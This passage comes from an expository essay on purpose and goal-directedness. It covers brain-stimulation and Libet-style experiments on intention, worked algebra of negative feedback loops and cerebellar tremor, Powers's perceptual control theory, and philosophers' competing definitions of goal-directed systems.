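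Even so, these urges were not quite purposes in the sense of the glass example. The drinker chooses to have the water without choosing how the elbow moves. Fried's patient had a strong urge to raise her right elbow, but there was no sign that she wanted to raise it for any further purpose.

Desmurget, Reilly and colleagues (2009), in *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans*, produced wishes to move by stimulating a different region, the parietal cortex, which lies further back in the brain. Their seven patients were awake during brain surgery. Stimulation on the right side gave patients a strong intention and desire to move the left hand, arm or foot, and stimulation on the left gave them an intention to move their lips and talk. When the surgeons increased the current, patients believed they had made the movements, although recordings showed no activity in their muscles.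 Discover's *Found a part of the brain that makes you want to move* quotes a 76-year-old man who, when a researcher asked whether he had moved, answered, "No. I had a desire to roll my tongue in my mouth." After a stronger pulse, a 42-year-old man said, "My hand, my hand moved."

Stimulating the premotor cortex, in front of the motor cortex, had the opposite effect. Desmurget and colleagues report that the patients' mouths and limbs visibly moved, but the patients firmly denied having moved.

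Michel Desmurget suggested that the stronger parietal current reached areas that simulate how an intended movement should unfold, and that the patients mistook the simulation for an actual movement. Feedback from the body would normally confirm or correct the simulation. The neuroscientist Patrick Haggard, quoted in The Psychologist, thought the next question was how the parietal contribution to such feelings differs from the frontal one that Fried had found.

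Desmurget's patients were few, and all of them needed brain surgery. *Illusory Sensation of Movement Induced by Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation* reports that magnetic stimulation over a parietal area produced no sensation of movement. It also notes that one of Desmurget's patients had a tumour near the site of stimulation, which might have caused the cortex to reorganise. However, the study mostly stimulated a different part of the parietal cortex, and it tested for a sensation of movement, not an intention to move. Its result limits how far one can generalise from Desmurget's patients but doesn't contradict what they reported.

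People can also fail to notice that they have stopped acting. *Direct electrical stimulation of the premotor cortex shuts down awareness* describes experiments in which awake patients performed a hand movement and reported on it while surgeons stimulated their brains. Stimulating either the premotor cortex or a sensory region stopped the hand, but patients stimulated in the premotor cortex did not know it had stopped.

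These patients were wrong about whether they were moving, but nothing suggests they were wrong about what they wanted. The man who reported a desire to roll his tongue presumably had that desire, even though an electrode had caused it. "Awareness of voluntary activity" covers both knowing one's goal and knowing that one is acting on it. The 1943 argument depends on people knowing their goals, whereas these experiments mainly cast doubt on whether people know what they are doing.

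### When awareness arrives

Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983), in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, raised the possibility that awareness comes too late to start an action. Participants watched a rotating clock and moved whenever they chose, then reported the clock's position when they first became aware of wanting to move. Scalp electrodes recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity that precedes such movements and that researchers measure by averaging over many repetitions.

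The readiness potential began at least several hundred milliseconds before the reported wish to move. Libet and colleagues note that this held even in series where people said that all 40 of their movements had come spontaneously. People also distinguished wanting to move from moving, and consistently put the wanting earlier. In *Do We Have Free Will?*, Libet (1999) later gave the usual figures of 550 milliseconds before the act for the start of the readiness potential and about 200 milliseconds for awareness.

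Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain can begin a voluntary act before the person has any ("at least recallable") awareness of a decision. The qualification is sensible, since someone might be briefly aware of a decision and then forget it. Libet thought a person could still veto the act after becoming aware of the wish, so he did not think his results excluded free will.

In 2012 Aaron Schurger and his colleagues proposed that the start of the readiness potential might not be the start of anything in particular. Their model treats brain activity before a self-paced movement as a level that rises and falls until it reaches a threshold, when the person moves. At each moment,

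change in level = steady push − leak + random fluctuation.

The steady push represents the instruction to move sooner or later. The leak grows with the level, so the level tends to settle below the threshold and usually crosses it only through a run of upward fluctuations.

If a researcher lines up many such recordings at the moment of movement and averages them, the average will climb gradually towards that moment, because every recording ends with the level reaching the threshold. The climb will look like preparation even if nobody had decided anything when it began. On this account, the decision comes when the level crosses the threshold. *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement* puts this crossing at roughly 150 milliseconds before the movement, close to when people report deciding.

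Schurger's group tested the model by having people press a button, sometimes at will and sometimes in response to an unpredictable sound. If the level is near the threshold when the sound comes, the response should be quick. The fastest responses should therefore follow a slow build-up that began well before the sound, when the person had no reason to be preparing to press. According to *Free Will and Neuroscience*, the experiment confirmed this. The result is strong because, on Libet's interpretation, such a build-up should mean that the person was already preparing to move.

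Schurger (2018), in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, pointed out that random activity in nervous systems drifts slowly, so that each moment resembles the one before, and examined how the model behaves with such noise. Researchers still debate what the fluctuations are and how they accumulate, as in Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023), *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*.

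Neither interpretation shows that people choose their purposes unconsciously. Libet's participants had agreed before the session to move from time to time and report when they felt the wish. In the terms of the glass example, they selected their purpose when they accepted the instructions, which left only the timing open. The readiness potential concerns the timing of a movement that served no further end. Someone who crosses a room for a glass of water because they are thirsty does have a further end, and an experiment on spontaneous movements can't establish when that purpose began.

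### How far awareness is a guide to purpose

None of this affects the claim that people got the concept of purpose from their own voluntary activity. A concept can still come from experience that is sometimes wrong, just as people learned about distance with eyes that are easily fooled.

Awareness is weaker evidence of purpose than Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow assumed. It remains a good guide to what a person wants, and there is no better way to find out why a stranger has walked into the kitchen than to ask. But people can feel sure they have moved when they have not, and can deny a movement that everyone in the operating theatre has seen. A surgeon can also give a patient an urge unconnected to anything the patient is doing. The patient who felt a need to do something with her right hand was aware of an urge but, unlike the drinker, had no goal to go with it.

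The claim that purpose is "a physiological fact" is somewhat better supported. Stimulating the brain can produce wishes to move, and a person's intention changes the effect of a magnetic pulse. But these results concern fairly simple wishes about limbs. None of the experiments produced a purpose like the drinker's, which would keep someone looking for another cup after finding the first one dirty.

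Animals and machines cannot report what they intend. The stimulated monkey's hand went to its mouth so naturally that an onlooker might well have thought the monkey meant to eat. The experimenters had reason to think otherwise, because the hand did not go round an obstacle in its path, as it would have if the monkey had been trying to reach its mouth.

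## Negative feedback and where the goal is located

An engineer can look for a machine's goal among the terms of the equations that describe how it works, even though the machine cannot report what it intends. For a simple feedback loop, two lines of algebra give a precise meaning to the claim that a goal controls behaviour. They also help explain why loops fail, as Rosenblueth and colleagues thought they had in patients with purpose tremor.

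### The loop in numbers

Imagine a heater that gives out heat in proportion to the error, unlike a furnace that is either on or off. Let p be the temperature of the room, d the temperature it would have with the heater off, and r the reference value on the dial. The gain, G, is the number of degrees the heater adds to the room for each degree of error. Then

p = d + G(r − p).

The temperature appears on both sides because it affects the heater and the heater affects it. Solving for p gives

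p = (d + Gr)/(1 + G).

Suppose r is 20, G is 99, and the room would be at 5 degrees without heating. The equation gives a room temperature of 19.85 degrees. If a cold front arrives and the unheated room would now be at −5, the equation gives 19.75. The 10-degree disturbance has cooled the room by 0.1 degrees, while the heater's contribution has risen from 14.85 degrees to 24.75. With a gain of only 9, the same cold front would cool the room by 1 degree, from 18.5 to 17.5.

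If someone turns the dial from 20 to 22 before the cold front arrives, the room warms from 19.85 to 21.83. So 99 per cent of a change in the reference value reaches the room, but only 1 per cent of a change in the weather does. In that sense, the dial determines the room's temperature much more than the weather does.

The room stops slightly short of 20 because this heater gives no heat when the error is zero. Powers, Clark and McFarland (1960) made the same point about control systems in general in *A General Feedback Theory of Human Behavior*, where they explained that when the surroundings resist, a small error remains, just large enough to sustain the output. Engineers often remove this error by making the output depend on the error accumulated over time.

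### Corrections that overshoot

The equation for p gives the value at which the loop settles, but some loops never settle. Suppose a machine corrects itself in steps, each based on its last reading. Let e(n) be the error after n corrections and k the fraction of the error that each correction is meant to remove. Ignoring the small error left over at rest,

e(n + 1) = (1 − k)e(n).

Starting from an error of 8, the next three errors depend on k as follows.

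| k | Next three errors | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4, 2, 1 | The error shrinks steadily |
| 1.5 | −4, 2, −1 | The machine overshoots, but each swing is smaller |
| 2.5 | −12, 18, −27 | Each swing is larger than the last |

At k = 2 the error would swing between 8 and −8 for ever. The machine with k = 2.5 always turns in the correct direction and fails only because it turns too far.

A high gain makes this kind of failure more likely. Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, considered a system whose output moves only a fraction K of the way towards its newly calculated value before the next reading. In the notation used here, k = K(1 + G). If the heater with a gain of 99 moved all the way each time, k would be 100, and an error of 8 would become −792. To remain stable, it must move less than a fiftieth of the way between readings. Wiener found a similar limit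 for a system that only delays its signal: the strength of the feedback cannot exceed 1. A loop can therefore have a high gain and delayed information only if it responds gradually.

### The tremor of cerebellar patients

Rosenblueth and colleagues compared a patient with a damaged cerebellum to a light-seeking machine that overshoots by more each time. He shows no obvious disorder at rest, but when he lifts a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback involved in purposeful movement.

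In the table's terms, the machine and this patient both behave as if k were above 2. Some patients do better, behaving more as if k were 1.5. *Dysmetria and Errors in Predictions* reports that in the finger-to-nose test, the finger may go past the nose and hit the cheek, then oscillate a few times before reaching the nose.

Wiener contrasted the cerebellar patient with one who has tabes dorsalis, a late effect of syphilis in which the spinal cord no longer conveys the position of the legs. The tabes patient watches his feet as he walks and cannot stand up blindfolded, because his feedback loop lacks information about where his legs are. The cerebellar patient still has his sense of position, and his tremor appears only when he attempts a task. The tremor of Parkinson's disease, by contrast, is typically worst at rest, and Wiener noted that some surgeons with the disease operate quite efficiently.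 He inferred that cerebellar injury disturbs the feedback used in voluntary tasks, not the feedback that maintains posture and muscle tone.

A correction can overshoot because it is too strong, or because it responds to an error that is out of date. Rosenblueth and colleagues blamed inadequate damping, and Wiener thought the cerebellum probably adjusted the strength of the muscles' response. Current accounts put more weight on delay. *Contribution of the Cerebellum to Predictive Motor Control* reports that sensory signals take tens to hundreds of milliseconds to reach the brain. A hand moving at one metre per second travels 15 centimetres in 150 milliseconds, so a person reaching for a glass who waited to see their hand arrive before stopping it would knock the glass over.

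Many researchers now think the cerebellum helps overcome this delay with internal models of the body. *Consensus Paper. Cerebellar Reserve* distinguishes a forward model, which predicts the sensory feedback a command will produce, from an inverse model, which calculates the command needed for a desired movement. With a forward model, the brain can begin correcting a movement before sensory feedback arrives.

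Lecture slides from Columbia University describe what happens without this anticipation. If something jerks a bent arm straighter, the biceps pulls it back, and the triceps normally contracts early to brake it. If an experimenter disables the cerebellum by cooling it, the triceps contracts late, and the arm overshoots and begins to swing back and forth.

In *Cerebellar patients have intact feedback control*, Zimmet, Cao and colleagues (2020) separated the strength of people's corrections from their timing. Eleven patients and eleven healthy people of similar age moved one elbow to keep a cursor on a dot. The dot's path combined 15 sine waves, which made it hard to predict. The patients' feedback gain matched that of the healthy participants, but the patients lagged further behind the dot. Zimmet and colleagues reproduced this difference with a model in which only the healthy people had a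 Smith predictor, an engineering device that simulates the effects of a controller's own commands to compensate for delayed feedback.

To compensate for the lag, they also shifted the cursor according to the hand's acceleration during a set of simple reaches, so that it showed the patients' movement slightly ahead of time. The patients then overshot and undershot less, which is good evidence that timing was at least part of the problem.

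The 1943 paper was therefore right to look for the cause of the tremor in a feedback loop and to connect that loop with the cerebellum. Its account of what goes wrong needs revising, since the patients' corrections seem to be of normal strength but late. Other work suggests that a missing predictor does not fully explain the tremor. *Pathophysiology of Cerebellar Tremor* points out that the swings of intention tremor, another name for purpose tremor, are irregular in size and timing, whereas a loop with a fixed k produces regular ones. It attributes the irregularity to a forward model that is working badly. *Feedback and feedforward control are differentially delayed in cerebellar ataxia* finds that the disease delays both corrections and predictive control, though not equally.

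### Controlling what the system senses

William Powers, a physicist by training, thought that psychologists had failed to benefit from cybernetics partly because they misread one of Wiener's diagrams of a feedback system. The arrow labelled "input", which enters from the left, represents the reference value, and engineers draw it as an input because a human operator sets it. Psychologists naturally took it for a stimulus. Powers argued that in an organism the reference value comes from inside and that outsiders cannot set it directly. He wrote that "another name for a natural reference signal is purpose".

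His theory, now called perceptual control theory, holds that control systems control what they sense, not what they do. When the cold front arrived, the heater's output changed by 9.9 degrees and the room's temperature by only 0.1, so the system was not holding its output constant. Strictly speaking, it controls the sensor's reading rather than the room's temperature. If a lamp placed beside the sensor before the cold front adds 2 degrees to its reading, the sensor will settle at 19.87 degrees and the room at 17.87, even though the loop is working as well as before.

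Powers tested the idea by asking people to use a stick to keep a bar of light on a screen level with a row of dots. The stick moved the bar up and down, but a computer added a slowly changing random number to the stick's effect. Participants could see the bar but not this disturbance. The bar stayed within about 2 per cent of the screen's range, because they moved the stick in almost a mirror image of the disturbance. For practised participants, the correlation between the stick and the disturbance was normally above 0.99, while the correlation between the stick and the bar was below 0.1.

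These figures would baffle an experimenter looking for the stimulus that caused the response, since participants could learn about the disturbance only from the bar. They make sense in a feedback loop because the better the person controls the bar, the less it moves, and the remaining movements are too small and irregular to resemble those of the stick. Powers estimated the gain at 30 or more, so by the equation for p, at most about 3 per cent of the disturbance reached the bar.

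He then changed the relation between the stick and the bar, so that the stick had a stronger effect in some positions than in others. Most people did not notice the change, although they adjusted their hand movements to suit it. A researcher who had recorded only the disturbance and the hand would have found a new "law" of behaviour for each setting of the computer, describing the computer rather than the person.

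When Powers asked people to hold the bar in "some other position", they picked one and held it there equally well. The apparatus hadn't changed, so the difference must have been in the people, which is a strong argument that something inside them set the reference value. It doesn't show that the brain contains a separate signal for that value and a part that compares it with sensation. Powers acknowledged that the equations he used in these experiments did not model the organism's interior.

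His picture of that interior comes from his paper with Clark and McFarland. They proposed that a higher control system's output sets the reference value for a lower system rather than moving muscles directly. The lower system then adjusts its own output until its sensations match that value. They reasoned that several systems driving the same muscles would work against each other. For example, a driver who wants to arrive by six might choose a speed, which determines how far to press the pedal and how strongly the leg should push.

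In *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, Cziko uses this hierarchy to distinguish two kinds of question. Asking why a man is buying a newspaper identifies a higher reference value, such as checking share prices, while asking how he will buy it identifies lower ones, such as reaching the shop. Lower values can change without conscious choice. At the start of a fever, a person may shiver under blankets although their temperature is already above normal, because the body has raised the temperature it maintains.

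Powers proposed eleven levels for humans. The experiments with the bar of light do not support that number, since they show only that people can hold a chosen quantity steady. There is better support for the weaker claim that reference values can change and that the body then maintains the new ones.

### The test for a controlled variable

If behaviour controls what a system senses, an investigator needs to find out which of its many inputs the system is controlling. In Powers's test, the investigator disturbs a candidate input and checks whether the system opposes the disturbance. Powers demonstrated the test with four bars side by side, each with its own random disturbance. The participant chose one bar and held it steady using a stick that moved all four at once, two of them in the opposite direction to the others.

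To find out whether the participant has chosen the second bar, an investigator would:

1. Record the movements of the stick and the disturbance to the second bar.
2. Calculate how much the bar would wander if the stick's movements had nothing to do with that disturbance.
3. Compare this with how much the bar actually wandered. If it moved as much as expected, the participant is not controlling it, and the investigator should try another bar. If it moved far less, the participant is probably opposing the disturbance.
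4. Cover the bar with a strip of cardboard. If the participant was controlling it by sight, it will start to wander.

Powers found that covering the chosen bar ended control, and that covering any or all of the others made no difference. Covering the bars matters because a thing can stay steady for reasons unrelated to the person watching it. It also gives evidence about which channel of information the loop uses, which pushing an object off course would not do by itself.

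The test improves considerably on the phrase "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", because two investigators who disagree can carry it out and compare results. However, they first have to think of the right candidate. In another experiment, Powers asked people to hold constant some aspect of the display other than the position of one bar. Some kept two bars level with each other while both moved up and down, which an investigator who tested only single bars would have missed. Powers counted at least 16 aspects of the display that a person could control.

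The test is also harder to interpret outside the laboratory. Cziko imagines offering a lift to a Mr Smith who is out walking. If Smith refuses, he may want exercise, but he may equally dislike the driver, so one would need to try several different disturbances to narrow the possibilities.

### Correcting only the errors that matter

Many tasks can be done in more than one way. Suppose someone has to press on a scale with both hands so that the total force is 10 units, and the left hand is pressing with 6 and the right with 3. A separate loop for each hand, with a reference value of 5, would reduce the left by 1 and increase the right by 2. But only the total matters, so adding half a unit to each would be enough.

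Emanuel Todorov and Michael Jordan based a theory on this idea in *Optimal Feedback Control as a Theory of Motor Coordination* (2002). They began with a cost function, a formula that scores a movement, for example by adding its final error to the effort it took. They then calculated the feedback rule with the lowest expected cost, given that senses and muscles are unreliable. Larger commands to the muscles produce larger random errors, so unnecessary corrections raise the expected cost. The best rule therefore corrects a deviation only if it interferes with the task, which Todorov and Jordan called the minimal intervention principle.

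In the scale example, if the variance that a correction adds is proportional to the square of its size, the separate loops add 1 + 4 = 5 units of variance, while the shared correction adds only 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If the hands were pressing with 6 and 4, the best rule would make no correction, but the separate loops would still adjust both hands.

Jörn Diedrichsen tested a similar case in 2007. People reached with both hands, controlling either a separate cursor with each hand or a single cursor midway between the two. When a force pushed one hand aside, only that hand corrected if there were two cursors, but both hands corrected if there was one. In 2021, Antoine De Comite and his colleagues changed the width of a target while people were already reaching for it. About 150 milliseconds later, their muscles were responding to a push in a way that suited the new target.

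These results don't refute Powers. He could say that the people with one cursor were controlling its position, much as his participants controlled the distance between two bars. The theories differ in how they find the controlled quantity. Powers finds it by introducing disturbances, whereas optimal feedback control uses the cost function to derive both the quantity and how strongly the person should correct each kind of error.

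Optimal feedback control also usually includes a forward model to estimate where the limb is now. In *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, Yin (2013), who follows Powers, objects to theories in which the brain predicts disturbances and computes its output from those predictions. Such a brain would need to know the masses of the limbs, the properties of the muscles and much else, and to do the calculation in real time. Yin compares it to a thermostat that uses the time of year and the colour of the leaves to calculate how much heat to supply.

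The objection is a good one against a controller that plans its whole output in advance. It has less force against optimal feedback control, which can correct the effects of a disturbance without foreseeing it. The cerebellar studies also suggest that people predict the results of their own commands, which they can do without predicting a gust of wind.

### What "the goal" names

Rosenblueth and colleagues used "goal" in two senses. They defined it as a final condition in which one object stands in a certain relation to another. But they also wrote of "signals from the goal" and of a goal that gives off light. In those passages the goal is an external object, such as a mouse or a ship, because a condition that does not yet exist cannot give off light.

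For Powers, the goal is the reference value, which exists inside the system while it is acting. Yin describes a thermostat's set temperature as a representation of a future state. That is reasonable as long as one remembers that the setting has its effect now and that the future state may never occur. If the furnace breaks down, a thermostat set to 25 degrees keeps that setting even though the room may never reach it.

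The difference between an external goal and an internal one is clearest when something deceives the system. Suppose a torpedo steers by the noise of a ship's propellers, turning until the sound is equally loud on both sides. If the ship tows a noisemaker, the torpedo will steer towards that and miss the ship. It has then failed if its goal was to reach the ship, but succeeded if its goal was to keep the difference in loudness at zero. Its steering mechanism contains a value for that difference but nothing that distinguishes a ship from a noisemaker. An engineer can use that value alone to explain how the torpedo turned, but has to mention ships to explain why the navy built it.

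A present internal value need not be a separate part or signal. Powers, Clark and McFarland noted that the comparison is often only implicit in how a device responds. In Watt's governor, the length of the arms and their linkage to the valve fix the speed the engine tends to keep. One can measure that speed and change it by adjusting the linkage, but nothing in the governor represents it the way a dial setting represents a temperature.

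In optimal feedback control, the cost function specifies the goal, which usually concerns the future, such as where the hand will be at the end of the movement. At each moment, a feedback rule controls the arm using an estimate of its present state. A researcher can write down the cost function without supposing that the brain contains one. A person might have learned the same rule through years of practice, in which case the cost function would describe what the rule achieves but play no part in moving the arm.

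## Goal-directedness: which systems count

If someone pushes a compass needle aside, it swings back towards north. Let θ be its angle from north, m the strength of its magnetism and B the horizontal strength of the Earth's field. For small angles,

turning force = −mBθ.

The minus sign means the force always acts against the deviation. The proportional heater described earlier had an equation of the same form, and both systems can settle slightly off target. A magnet placed nearby, for example, leaves the needle resting slightly off north.

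Many people would say that a torpedo following a ship has a goal, but hardly anyone would say so of a compass needle. Philosophers have therefore looked for a condition that the torpedo meets and the needle does not. Six cases are enough to compare their proposals: a compass needle, a pendulum that friction brings to rest, a planet, a thermostat, a target-seeking torpedo and a bacterium swimming towards food. The bacterium *E. coli* cannot steer. It swims in a fairly straight line, tumbles into a random new direction, and swims again. Because it tumbles less often when the concentration of food has been rising, it gradually moves towards the food.

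### The compass needle and the car

Taylor brought up the compass needle in his 1950 criticism of Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow. He thought ordinary causes explained their examples well enough. The needle even seems to have negative feedback, because when it swings past north, its new angle produces a force that opposes the swing. The objection therefore challenges the narrower term "teleological" as well as "purposeful".

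Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the same year. They could have excluded the needle as passive, but in this reply they dropped the restriction to active behaviour. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* quotes the passage where they wrote that it seemed desirable to regard the needle's return as purposeful, "with the final resting orientation as the goal".

Another example from their reply, quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*, suggests why. A car follows a man along a road "with the clear purpose of running him down". They asked what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls replaced the human driver. They held that scientists must be able to recognise purpose from the act itself, without studying or speculating about what is inside the thing that acts. This principle makes it hard to exclude the needle, because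 someone could build a compass in which a sensor and a small motor turned the pointer exactly as the Earth's field turns a magnetised one, and nobody could tell the two apart by watching.

The car example shows how little the driver matters to a description of the chase. The man in the road needs to know how fast the car is going and whether it turns when he does, and the answers are the same whoever or whatever is driving. But the example starts with a car that is plainly pursuing someone, so it can't help to decide which movements count as pursuit. Taylor went on to require beliefs and desires, which would exclude all six cases.

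Von Glasersfeld found the needle a misleading example. In *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* he argues that the same signal can have different results in a feedback device, depending on the device's reference value. A reading of 20 degrees starts a furnace set to 22 but not one set to 18. The magnetic field alone determines a compass needle's resting direction, as the wind does a weathervane's. An ordinary compass does differ from a thermostat in this way, but the difference is easy to remove. With a light spring attached, the needle's resting angle would also depend on how tightly the spring was wound. The needle would then have an adjustable setting, but it would still be strange to say that it had acquired a goal.

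### When an ending is not an aim

The philosopher Hans Jonas attacked a different part of the definition in *A Critique of Cybernetics* (1953). Rosenblueth and colleagues had argued that clocks are not purposeful because they have no "final condition", but Jonas pointed out that a clock has one because it eventually runs down. If a goal is just the condition in which a process ends, then the goal of a clock is to run down and the goal of life is death.

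Jonas was exploiting two meanings of "end". The end of a journey may be the traveller's intended destination or the place where the car broke down. The 1943 definition was supposed to pick out the first kind of end without mentioning intention, but the word "final" cannot distinguish it from the second.

The definition also required a goal to involve a definite relation to another object or event. This helps to rule out a clock's stopping as a goal, since it isn't clear what that relation would be. Negative feedback gives a better reason not to count death as a goal. A wounded animal's blood clots and a feverish one's temperature comes down again, so the body's corrections mostly work against dying. But this reason applies only to what the 1943 paper called teleological behaviour, not to its wider definition of purpose, which required no continuing corrections.

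A planet is not goal-directed, even though it keeps to its orbit for millions of years, because its motion has no final condition. If a passing star pulled it slightly off course, it would settle into a new orbit, and nothing in its motion would restore the old one. Its orbit stays regular because nothing disturbs it, whereas a thermostat keeps a room's temperature steady despite disturbances.

### Separating the signal from the energy

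One way to exclude the needle is to bring back a more exact version of the restriction that Rosenblueth and Wiener dropped. A system would be goal-directed only if it corrects deviations by negative feedback and the energy for the correction comes from a different source than the signal controlling it. The sound of a ship's propellers barely moves the diaphragm of a torpedo's microphone, while a battery drives the torpedo through the water. A thermostat's sensor takes in a tiny amount of heat and controls a furnace that burns gas. The bacterium detects a few molecules of food and swims on energy from food it has already digested.

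The needle fails this test because the field that determines its direction also supplies the energy to turn it. A displaced pendulum fails because it returns using the energy that someone gave it by lifting the bob. The planet fails too, because it makes no corrections. The feedback requirement is also needed to exclude a mousetrap, which stores its own energy and releases it at a light touch but corrects nothing once it has snapped shut.

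This sorts the six cases neatly but is less convincing elsewhere. Some yachts carry a wind vane linked directly to the rudder. If the boat turns off course, the wind strikes the vane at a different angle and pushes it over, and the vane turns the rudder to bring the boat back. The wind provides both the signal and the force. An electric autopilot can hold the same course using a sensor and a battery-powered motor. Only the autopilot would count as goal-directed, though it is not clear why a separate power source should matter so much.

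### Responses that match their circumstances

Gerd Sommerhoff, who described the rat that swims to its food in a flooded maze, offered a definition in *Analytical Biology* (1950) that mentions neither energy nor feedback. He called the relation he was defining directive correlation. It holds between a response R and a circumstance E, with respect to a later result G. In simplified form, his conditions are:

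1. Some earlier variable influences both E and R. Sommerhoff called this the coenetic variable, from a Greek word for "common".
2. For every value that this variable might have taken within a certain range, the resulting E and R together bring about G.
3. If the E that goes with one value had met the R that goes with another, G would not have followed.

Wiener and Bigelow's anti-aircraft predictor would have been a clear case of goal-directedness if it had worked. The coenetic variable is the plane's course before the gun fires. It influences both where the plane will be when the shell arrives (E) and, through the predictor, where the gun points (R). If the plane had flown further to the left, the gun would have pointed further to the left and the shell would still have hit it, whereas a shot aimed for the original course would have missed.

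Sommerhoff also required E and R to be independent, in the sense that the laws of nature alone would allow any value of one to occur with any value of the other. Unless something connects them, a gun can point in any direction regardless of where the plane is. The needle and the pendulum do not meet this condition, because the size of the displacement fixes the restoring force by law. The planet is excluded because it has no G that survives disturbance. The torpedo and the thermostat qualify, and so does the bacterium, at least on average, since the position of the food affects both where the bacterium has to go and how often it tumbles.

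The definition also covers a snake's strike at a frog, which is too fast for the snake to correct. The frog's position at the start of the strike influences both where the frog is a moment later and where the snake's head goes. The strike, an awkward case for Rosenblueth and colleagues, therefore counts as goal-directed even though it involves no feedback.

But some objects seem to meet the definition of directive correlation too easily. Clockmakers used to build pendulums with both steel and brass rods. In warm weather the steel rods expanded and lowered the bob, while the brass rods expanded and raised it by the same amount. Temperature is the coenetic variable, the two expansions are E and R, and a constant length is G. No law of nature requires steel rods to be paired with brass ones. So the pendulum rod appears to be directively correlated with respect to its own length, although it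 is just a well-chosen set of metal bars. One could accept it as a very simple case of goal-directedness, but then it is hard to see why the needle should not also count.

### Many routes to one result

The philosopher Richard Braithwaite put the emphasis on the variety of conditions under which a system reaches its goal. In *Teleological Explanation* (1947) he considered a system that starts in a given state, together with all the sets of outside conditions that it might meet. Some of these sets would lead it to the goal G. Braithwaite called that class the variancy of the system with respect to G:

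variancy = all sets of conditions under which the system reaches G.

Behaviour is plastic if its variancy has more than one member, and the larger the variancy, the more plastic the behaviour. A guided torpedo's variancy includes every combination of currents and course changes by the target ship that still ends in a hit. An unguided torpedo's variancy is much smaller, because a single turn by the ship would make it miss.

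Plasticity captures something important about goals, and later accounts have kept it. Kodaj's *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology* builds on it to define a kind of teleology that most physicalists would say does not exist. But plasticity excludes very little. A pendulum comes to rest at the bottom of its arc after almost any push, and a compass needle returns to north from almost any angle. Jonas gives even stronger counterexamples. Animals die under all known conditions, so death has the largest variancy of all, and a clock runs down however far someone winds it.

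Braithwaite partly anticipated this. He thought a teleological explanation was worth giving only when people had learned the variancy from past experience, without working it out from causal laws. On that view, explaining a pendulum by its goal is pointless because mechanics already predicts where it will stop. But an engineer can predict the torpedo's course from its circuits, while a sailor on the ship may know only that torpedoes of this type follow ships. The explanation would then be worth giving to the sailor but not to the engineer, even though the torpedo is the same. The condition also fails to exclude death, which people expected long before they understood its causes. Braithwaite's condition is a sensible rule for when to give a teleological explanation, but it cannot determine which systems are goal-directed.

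### Nagel's search for independence

Ernest Nagel, who defended what he called the system-property view, required persistence as well as plasticity. For Nagel, a system is plastic if it can reach its goal by different paths or from different starting points. It is persistent if, within limits, it adjusts its behaviour when something inside or outside it would otherwise keep it from the goal. His standard example was the water content of human blood, which stays close to 90 per cent. The kidneys remove more water from the blood when someone drinks a lot, and the muscles release more into it when someone sweats.

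A marble in a bowl is a problem for the view that plastic and persistent systems are goal-directed. It rolls to the bottom from any point on the side, and if someone flicks it, it rolls back. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau calls this the equilibrium problem, because practically anything that returns to balance is both plastic and persistent. Nagel did not want to accept all these systems, because he thought the term "goal-directed" would be superfluous if it applied to nearly every process.

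He therefore adopted a version of Sommerhoff's independence requirement: the value of one variable at a given moment had to be compatible, within limits, with any value of the others. He did not make clear which variables he meant, so Bedau tries several possibilities. If any two independent variables will do, a pendulum hanging from a rubber band qualifies, because gravity and the air temperature both affect its swing. If there must be two independent restoring forces, a steel bob swinging above a magnet qualifies. Requiring the restoring forces to be coordinated would exclude the kidneys and muscles, each of which responds only to the water in the blood.

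Nagel's last version of the criterion requires disturbances and corrections to be independent except for the balance that the system itself brings about. Requiring complete independence would exclude the pendulums, but it would also exclude every working goal-directed system, since such a system matches its corrections to its disturbances. Nagel's example was Watt's governor. If someone disconnects it from the engine, the engine can run at any speed however far the governor's arms spread, so the balance depends on how people have put the parts together.

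Bedau replies that the same is true of the marble. If someone shatters the bowl, the marble no longer returns after a push, so this balance also depends on an arrangement of parts. Although gravity cannot be reversed, the bowl can be turned upside down, just as a governor can be connected the wrong way round so that it opens the valve as the engine speeds up. A marble balanced on top of the upturned bowl will roll further away after the slightest push. It is hard to see how independence alone separates the governor from the bowl.

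Bedau concludes that such attempts fail because they try to do without any notion of value. This conclusion may be premature. None of his pendulums has its own energy supply, so adding the energy requirement to persistence and plasticity would exclude all of them, and the marble too. It would also exclude the yacht's wind vane. Someone who cares more about excluding marbles than about including wind vanes could accept that, but it would be a choice about how to use the term rather than a discovery about goals.

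According to Okasha's *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022), the biologist Ernst Mayr called a process goal-directed if a program inside the system guides it to an endpoint. In organisms the program is chiefly genetic, though learning can modify it. Mayr thought that negative feedback made such a process more precise but was not essential to it. Unlike the marble, the bacterium meets this definition. Nagel objected that the knee reflex is also programmed but does not seem goal-directed, and that nobody judges whether an animal has a goal by inspecting its program. Okasha rightly finds the last point weak, because how people recognise a thing may differ from what makes it that thing, but he also questions Mayr's reliance on genetic programs.

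### Behaviour that occurs because of its result

Perry had denied that a furnace lights because of what lighting it will achieve. Larry Wright made this "because" the centre of his account in *Teleological Explanations* (1976). A system S does B for the sake of G if and only if:

1. B tends to bring about G.
2. B occurs because it tends to bring about G.

The second condition concerns a tendency that behaviour has now, given present circumstances, so it does not require G to act from the future. For example, turning left tends to bring a torpedo closer to a ship on its left, even if the torpedo never reaches it.

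Wright's formula excludes Jonas's examples more convincingly than Braithwaite's does. An animal's breathing uses up its tissues slightly and so may tend, in the long run, towards its death, but the animal does not breathe because of that. The formula also excludes the planet, but the pendulum is harder to exclude. A bob to the right of its resting point moves left, which tends to bring it to rest at the bottom. On the other side, moving left would not have that tendency, and the bob would move right instead. Its direction therefore varies with what would bring it to the bottom, much as the torpedo's varies with what would bring it to the ship. If that is enough for Wright's "because", the pendulum and the needle are goal-directed.

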